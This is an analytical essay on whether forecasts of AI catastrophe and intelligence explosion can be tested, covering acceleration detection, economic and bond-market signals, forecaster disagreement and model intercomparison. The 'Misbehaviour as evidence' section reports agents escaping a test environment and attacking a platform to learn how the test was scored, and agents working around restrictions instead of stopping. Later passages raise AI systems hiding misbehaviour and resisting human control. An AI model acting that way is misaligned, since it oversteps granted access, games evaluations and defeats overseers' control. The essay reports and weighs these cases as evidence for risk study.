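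OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, up from less than one before June. This figure measures the agents' running time rather than their results. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

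### Scoring the forecasts

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for its authors to grade them later. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Computing power was mostly on schedule, but the speed-up of AI research was behind, mainly because AI Futures Project had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. By August 2026 the overall grade had risen to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, AI would automate coding by mid-2027, and at 60%, by early 2028.

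These scores are respectable, although the forecasters chose the questions and how to score them. The scores provide little evidence about the scenario's runaway growth in 2027, the part that alarmed people, because an accelerating curve and a steady one can look alike for the first year or two.

Evidence could contradict a simpler forecast from AI Futures Project sooner. It assumes that the extra speed AI gives programmers doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August were that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automated when programmers were 20 times as fast. On these guesses, programmers should be three times as fast after five months, five times as fast after ten, and 20 times as fast after about 21, when the extra speed will have doubled about 4.2 times. Anyone could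 check the first two predictions by next summer if they had a sound way to measure programmers' speed, which METR's experiment no longer provides.

### How soon anyone could tell

If AI software starts improving twice as fast, that might be a single jump or the start of a feedback loop. Li and colleagues calculate how long an ideal observer would need to tell steady progress from accelerating progress. The observer sees every software improvement as it happens and knows how often improvements arrived at the start. The average wait between improvements stays the same if progress is steady, while each improvement shortens the next wait by a known proportion if progress is accelerating. The observer decides once and must have at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

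For small improvements, the number needed is approximately

n = (12 × z²)^(1/3) ÷ ℓ^(2/3),

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate and ℓ is the logarithm of the factor by which each improvement raises the speed of progress. If each improvement makes software 10% better, Chan and colleagues' parameters give an ℓ of 0.39 × ln(1.1), or 0.037, so n is about 29. The exact calculation gives 30, because after 29 the chance of error is still 5.4%. On average the 30th improvement arrives 11.4 months into a run that should last 17.0 months. By then software is about 17 times as good as at the start and is improving three times as fast.

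| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision (months) | Average time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |

Early improvements are nearly useless as evidence because the second wait is only about 4% shorter than the first. Many small steps reveal the trend sooner than a few large ones. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, and Li and colleagues stress that the dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

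A real observer would do worse. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that an observer who did not know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. In the 10% case that means about 48 improvements, which would take 14 months and leave less than three months. People outside the companies see occasional product releases instead of every improvement, and they do not know when the acceleration began. But they can look at things the model leaves out, such as whether AI has taken over the research.

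Some responses would have to start before there was anything to detect. In the version of the model where each improvement is a doubling, there is a 5% chance that the whole run of improvements takes less than 2.15 times the current doubling time. A government that needs a year to prepare and wants to be 95% sure of being ready must therefore start while the doubling time is still above 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues' calculation begins at 4.5 months, which is already too late for that government.

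*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes testing more directly whether the rate of improvement rises more than proportionally with capability. This works if everyone agrees on how to measure capability. On an efficiency scale, steady exponential growth means that the rate of improvement is exactly proportional to capability. On many benchmark indexes, the same growth is a straight line, so the rate of improvement is constant. The threshold therefore has to change with the scale, and a poor choice of scale could hide an explosion or make one appear where there is none.

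### Signs in the economy

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot also predicted a singularity by extrapolating a curve. They fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of population figures, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, and the world's population is now far below the curve.

The economist William Nordhaus used a more robust method than extending one curve in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He asked what else should change if computers were about to replace labour and push growth up without limit. Productivity growth should accelerate, capital should take a rising share of national income, and information technology should make up a rising share of capital. Most of his tests counted against a singularity in the near future. Capital's share had been rising, but far too slowly to bring one soon.

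His data predate today's AI, but AI Frontiers checked similar signs in May 2026. In most American sectors, fewer than 10% of firms were using AI, according to the Census Bureau. Pay gaps between occupations were not shrinking, though they should be if AI were learning to do hard jobs as well as easy ones. Patents per researcher showed no upturn either. This last sign already looks dated in at least one field. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, and withdrew only three the next day over an error.

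Economic statistics could look normal during an intelligence explosion inside AI companies. Patents take years to file and wages years to adjust, while Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration takes 17 months. Nordhaus's tests are better for judging whether AI will transform the economy over decades than for warning of a sudden change.

### Market prices

Prices should respond sooner, because investors try to anticipate. In the simplest theory of saving,

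real interest rate = impatience + hazard rate + (utility curvature × growth in consumption).

People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later or think they may not live to spend their savings, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest.

| What people expect | Impatience | Hazard rate | Curvature × growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% | 0% | 1 × 2% | 3% |
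| An AI boom | 1% | 0% | 1 × 10% | 11% |
| A serious risk of extinction | 1% | 8% | 1 × 2% | 11% |

An expected boom and an expected catastrophe both raise the rate, here by the same amount. We therefore could not infer from high long-term rates which outcome investors expected, but low rates would suggest that investors expected neither. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024). They also found that long-term real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth, as the theory requires. When they first published the idea in January 2023, real yields on 30-year American government bonds were about 1.5%, from which they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

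*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how American bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple theory, this means investors came to expect slower growth, or thought both extinction and extreme abundance less likely. But a release moves prices only if it surprises investors, so an impressive model that falls short of the rumours could also lower yields. The study also covers few releases, and plenty of other news in the weeks after each one could have affected yields.

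It is hard to profit from being right about extinction. Someone who expects it in ten years gains by borrowing now and spending the money, but few lenders will offer a large unsecured loan for 30 years. If such people can't trade on their belief, it hardly affects interest rates. Rates also respond to government deficits, central banks, and AI companies' borrowing to build data centres, so they can change even if nobody believes in an explosion.

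Uncertainty about growth lowers real interest rates, because people who fear a bad outcome save more. In a standard extension of the formula with a curvature of 2, raising the uncertainty about a year's growth from 2 percentage points to 20 lowers the rate by about 8 points, enough to cancel the whole effect of the extinction risk in the table.

Even without these problems, the test could detect only the highest estimates. An 8% yearly hazard means a 55% chance of extinction within a decade. By contrast, Carlsmith's original 5% estimate, spread evenly up to 2070, would add about 0.1 percentage points to interest rates, less than they often move in a week.

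### Misbehaviour as evidence

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR investigated the attack and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Fortune (2026) reported in September that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that the company had not disclosed the incident. In October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

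How far this should change anyone's mind depends on how surprising it would have been otherwise:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

Carlsmith gave 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, to his third premise, that systems which avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than systems that don't but are still attractive to deploy. Suppose incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if the premise is true, and a 60% chance if it is false, since careless testing of capable agents might produce them anyway. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the premise to 50% and his overall probability of catastrophe from 5.1% to 6.4%. Someone who put the second chance at only 30% would have a ratio of 3, and should raise the premise to 67% and the overall probability to 8.6%.

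Incidents with a shared cause, such as one flaw in how companies reward their models, shouldn't each count in full.

The July attack is better evidence for some steps than for others. Agents trying to do well on a test gained access that nobody had given them. This is roughly what the power-seeking theorems predict, because access is useful for many goals, including trivial ones. It is now hard to argue that AI systems never behave this way outside thought experiments. But Thorstad objected that wanting some power is very different from disempowering humanity, and an attack aimed at finding out how a test was scored does little to answer him.

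The incidents also bear on whether people will correct problems in time. After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. Carlsmith hoped for this kind of response to a warning. In August the company restricted its new Astra model further, and the computing power used for Astra's reinforcement learning fell by 59% in the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. Restricting one dangerous system may therefore do little to slow AI development as a whole, which supports the argument from the race models for rules that cover all of a company's research.

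Neither company's record implies that today's systems are likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low". METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Low risk now is consistent with quantitative models such as Gan's, in which most of the danger comes at the end of the takeoff period.

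### A debate about what would change people's minds

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, to look for evidence that would settle their disagreement early. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants spent weeks discussing the subject and looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most, but hardly anyone's estimate moved towards the other group's.

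One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by about one point, or 5%.

An invented example shows why answering a good question may do little to reduce disagreement. A worried forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks the evaluator is as likely as not to find this ability. She would go to 25% if it did and 15% if it didn't. A sceptic at 0.1% would go to 0.5% if it did. The finding would multiply the sceptic's estimate by five, but he starts so low that this adds only 0.4 points, while the forecaster's estimate rises by 5. The gap between them would therefore widen from 19.9 points to 24.5, even though both became more worried.

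When the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low wellbeing and a large fall in population, the worried group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon and how completely things would go wrong. Questions that resolve by 2030 can help test whether AI is advancing as fast as the worried group expects, but they can't provide much evidence about the year 2500.

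### What can be tested in time

| Claim | Evidence against it | Available before a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| AI research will accelerate once AI does it | Progress stays steady after AI has taken over the work | Yes, but perhaps with only months to spare |
| AI will transform the economy | Wages, adoption and research output barely change as AI improves | Yes, after a delay of years |
| More capable AI will seek power more often | Better audits find less of it in stronger systems | Partly, because a capable system might hide it |
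| Safety work removes most of the danger | Known failures persist despite much more work on them | Only for failures that people survive and notice |
| People could not stop a takeover | People stop serious attempts by highly capable systems | Partly, because later systems may be stronger |
| A loss of control would be permanent | People regain control | No |

EleutherAI predicts that observed misbehaviour will rise as AI does more of the work. This prediction belongs with the third claim, and companies could already test it.

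The simplest test, waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, is nearly useless. The chance of getting through two years without one is 85% if the hazard is 8% a year and 99.8% if it is 0.1% a year, so two safe years favour the lower hazard by a ratio of only about 1.2. Someone who initially thought the two hazards equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 46%.

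## Proposals for making the estimates comparable, and the case against trying

Waiting won't settle the dispute, but researchers could make sure their estimates refer to the same event. The meaning of a figure can change as people repeat it. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". Later that month, The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gave a 10% chance a much earlier deadline. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) did the same, though it quotes Hubinger's words. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year. If the deadline is the start of 2030, the same risk is about 3% a year, and at that rate the ten-year risk would be 27%.

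### Reporting the same thing

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, as Harford (2026) describes it in *The problem with P(doom)*, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and set a deadline. Much of the debate about AI does neither. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes are supposed to be as bad as extinction and exactly what hazard people mean by "AI".

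A single outcome won't suit every model, because some define catastrophe by deaths and others by loss of control. Modellers could instead publish the figure that converts one into the other. Suppose one model gives a 20% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and another gives a 5% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by then. If both modellers think that a quarter of takeovers would be that deadly, and that AI wouldn't kill so many people without a takeover, their estimates agree, since a quarter of 20% is 5%.

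Modellers could also report probabilities under common scenarios, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does for slow and rapid AI progress. The scenarios would have to fix the amount of safety work as well as the speed of progress. This is difficult, according to a commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Climate researchers can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but a future with no AI safety work isn't realistic, because customers want products that follow instructions and AI companies therefore try to make their systems controllable.

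Publishing a model's code lets other people rerun it. A parameter sheet, listing each input with its value, source and degree of confidence, shows them what they might want to change. Such a sheet would have shown that Gan's two papers took their 75% from the same blog post. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests recording which new facts, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, would invalidate each assumption, and updating the model when one emerges. Models of cyberattacks can't be fully open, since a detailed account of how an attack succeeds would also help attackers. Participants in the workshop behind the paper preferred publishing the broad findings and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. This is no reason to withhold the code of models like Jones's, which contain nothing dangerous.

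Sharing components would go further. If several race models used the same calculation of how long the takeoff period lasts, for example, any difference between their results would have to come from somewhere else. But an error in a shared component would affect every model that used it, and the models might then agree only because they shared the error.

### Swapping inputs

Two teams that publish different risk estimates may have used different inputs, different model structures, or both. They can find out which by running each model on the other's inputs. In the earlier example, an AI system has to get past three barriers to cause a disaster. Suppose the first team thinks that each barrier fails 10% of the time and that the failures are independent. The second team thinks that each fails 30% of the time and that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats all three.

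| Chance of disaster | Each barrier fails 10% of the time | Each barrier fails 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| A tenth of failures have a shared cause | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The teams would publish 0.1% and 5.1%. In the other two cells, changing only the failure rate would raise the first team's figure 27-fold, and adding only the shared cause would raise it about 11-fold. The teams should therefore start by testing how often single barriers fail, which is also easier to measure.

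Froolow did something similar by running two versions of a model on the same survey answers, which gave 9.8% and 6.7%. No one has organised this kind of exercise across the main models of AI catastrophe. Many of them couldn't be included yet because they leave out variables that the others need.

### Thirty years of climate comparisons

Climate researchers have done this since 1995 through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. Dozens of groups run the same experiments on their own models. In one experiment, each group starts with a preindustrial climate and suddenly quadruples the carbon dioxide in the air. Every group makes the same change, so differences in warming come almost entirely from the models.

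The models have not converged. In the project's fifth round, they gave between 2.1°C and 4.7°C of eventual warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. In the sixth, the range was 1.8°C to 5.6°C. But the comparisons showed that the difference came largely from how clouds respond to warming, so researchers knew what to study. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used temperature records, evidence about ancient climates and studies of clouds to narrow its own likely range from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Some of the models that projected the most future warming had also overestimated the warming of recent decades.

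AI researchers could copy climate modelers' method of comparison, but they have nothing like the temperature record to check the results against. Their closest equivalent to quadrupling carbon dioxide might be a year's pause for safety research. Gan's model and Bostrom's example already produce very different results for such a pause.

Models that combine climate with economics and energy are a closer parallel, because they also have to represent human behaviour. The organisers of a comparison choose the question, scenarios and variables, and the teams run their models and send in the results. *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (2025) reports that most scenarios in the IPCC's database come from such projects, but that not every team can join them. The paper proposes a platform open to anyone with a suitable model, and warns that it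 would need staff and money and that the quality of the results could vary widely. Uneven quality would be a bigger problem for AI, since models of AI catastrophe range from journal articles to blog posts.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* favours averaging several models, with more weight on those that predict better. Weather forecasters can do this because they find out every day which models were right. Weights for models of AI catastrophe would be guesses, so the models' individual results would be more informative than the average.

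Workshop participants also liked the idea of an IPCC for AI, but they were wary of the IPCC's weaknesses. It works by consensus, which lets governments press for cautious wording, and it has tended to understate how fast the climate would change. AI companies would also have strong reasons to press for low estimates.

### Why some people would rather have no number

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, though not to researchers making them. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail for extinction from AI.

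Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of a reference class, meaning a group of similar drivers. Extinction caused by AI has no reference class, since nothing like it has happened. A good theory can sometimes make up for the lack of one. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any they have observed. But no comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it.

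That leaves trust in the forecaster's judgement. In the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less and another quarter at 12% or more, so some of them were far off. A good record of forecasting elections wouldn't show which ones, because elections are so unlike AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring barely penalizes people for exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with reasonable confidence which was better.

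That number is so large partly because only 1% of the events in their example are rarer than 1%. A tournament of only rare events would work much faster. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events, and those probabilities were correct, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. We would still have to assume that skill with other rare events carries over to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor would reasonably doubt that.

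They also thought that if any estimates deserved weight, it was those of the superforecasters, not the AI experts. The tournament's results so far don't support this, since the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters overall and more accurate about AI progress.

Harford objects that even an accurate number can be the wrong thing to know. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't consider whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. The forecast could have been perfect and still have misled them. Similarly, a government can't tell from a 10% chance of doom whether to worry more about terrorists, careless companies or the AI systems themselves. This is a good objection to a bare estimate, but it applies less to Carlsmith's premises or Gan's model, which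 at least describe what leads to the catastrophe.

Others worry about how people will interpret a number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that people hear Hubinger's 10% as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, compares this to a financial adviser who tells a client there is a 0.05% chance of losing all their savings, then admits it was a guess. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere. Listeners can also misjudge what a number implies. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

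Formal models could make this worse, because a figure like 5.1% looks as if someone measured it. Some workshop participants had the same concern about very detailed models and would settle for estimates that are right to within a factor of ten. Rounding the figures and stating which inputs are guesses would help.

### Refusing to estimate

In 2023 Cowen argued that nobody had foreseen what printing or fossil fuels would do, that every particular future for AI is a distant possibility, and that we should go ahead with AI. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that having no idea what will happen is no reason to think it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien ship a hundred miles long heading for Earth, he argued, we would be right to worry even though we knew nothing about its purpose.

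Alexander agrees that reference classes don't help. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since it took up farming, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times, a more intelligent human species has appeared and its predecessor has died out, which suggests a risk near 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this kind of problem that the estimates shouldn't guide policy, while Alexander concludes that we have to make our best guess anyway and puts the risk at 33%.

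He goes too far when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a 50% probability. He rejects the argument that extinction is only 1% likely because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes, since nothing makes those outcomes equally likely. The same objection applies when there are only two. If we split survival into a future that AI transforms and one that it hardly changes, giving the three outcomes equal probabilities would put extinction at 33% instead of 50%. Ignorance is a reason not to assume the risk is zero, but it doesn't justify a specific probability.

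Governments also can't avoid acting as if the risk were high or low. Suppose a safety rule would cost each American $1,000 and remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. If a life is worth $10 million, as American agencies assume, the rule is worth its cost when the risk is above 0.1%, because 0.001 × 0.1 × $10 million = $1,000. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%. It doesn't need to know whether the risk is 2% or 20%, since either would justify the rule. But it does need to know whether the rule would remove a tenth of the risk, and nobody has good evidence on that either.

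Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose choosing policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A commenter asked whether the policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high. The same commenter noticed that the essay expects restrictions on AI development to increase the risk of extinction. That forecast is surprisingly confident, given that Narayanan and Kapoor think the subject can't be forecast.

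Fixed requirements can reduce reliance on the estimates. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with safety guarantees against specified unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet offer many such guarantees, because they don't understand their systems well enough.

### An outsider's attempt

A model can also be useful to people who don't believe its output, because it makes them identify the step they reject. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) tries to do this without equations. He explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be. He sorts the debate into layers, starting with the objections that occur to people straight away, then the standard replies, then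 the replies to those, and so on.

His own main objection in January 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now regards most of his arguments from that time as first-layer ones. The power-seeking theorems offer one possible reply, since they require only that a system plans towards some goal, not that it wants things as people do. Thorstad's criticisms of the theorems would then belong to the third layer. This kind of map can show two people where they disagree, but it takes a formal model to show how much that disagreement affects the total risk.

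Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The result is the same whether the risk starts at 1% or at 30%, so people with very different p(doom)s could agree that the work was worthwhile. They would need to compare estimates of how much the work would reduce the risk, which are much rarer than estimates of the total risk.

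### What survives of the minimum-wage comparison

Common standards could give AI researchers the first two of the five conditions for comparability, a shared outcome and a shared unit. They can't provide many separate instances, because humanity can go extinct only once.

The technology also changes too fast for old results to stay useful. Economists still learn something from New Jersey's restaurants in 1992 because restaurants today are similar businesses. If METR's time horizon keeps growing at its recent rate, in two years AI systems will handle tasks about 48 times as long as they can now, and safety measurements made today may not apply to them.

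Intermediate quantities avoid the first problem and part of the second. One candidate, modelled on the own-wage elasticity, would be

misbehaviour elasticity = (% change in the rate of serious misbehaviour) ÷ (% change in capability),

with the same audit and the same amount of oversight throughout. If the time horizon doubles and misbehaviour per task rises by 20%, the elasticity is 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2. Someone who thinks that more capable systems are harder to align should expect a positive number, and someone who thinks that they understand our intentions better should expect a negative one. Every new model from every company would be another instance. Dividing by capability instead of time would also let researchers compare a year of slow progress with a year of fast progress. They would still argue about what counts as serious misbehaviour, but if they kept the records, they could recount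 them under each definition, as economists can with jobs and jobs per head.

Some measurable quantities would not be worth the trouble. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by exam performance.

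Another difference would remain even with better definitions. People in the minimum-wage debate measure jobs, which are what they care about, whereas a misbehaviour rate is only a stand-in for catastrophe and can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but when researchers tested them against a placebo, more patients died on the drugs. Training that removes visible misbehaviour could fail in a similar way if it taught AI systems to hide their misbehaviour.

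Actual losses are a more direct measure. Tetlock is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters predict disasters of increasing size, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage up to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance that AI causes the largest of these below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. We could check the forecasts of smaller disasters fairly soon, and Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger ones from them. Astronomers can reason this way about asteroids because a large asteroid is just a bigger version of a small one. But an AI takeover might depend on planning and concealment that play no part in a billion-pound accident, and then we would learn little about it from even a long record of accidents.
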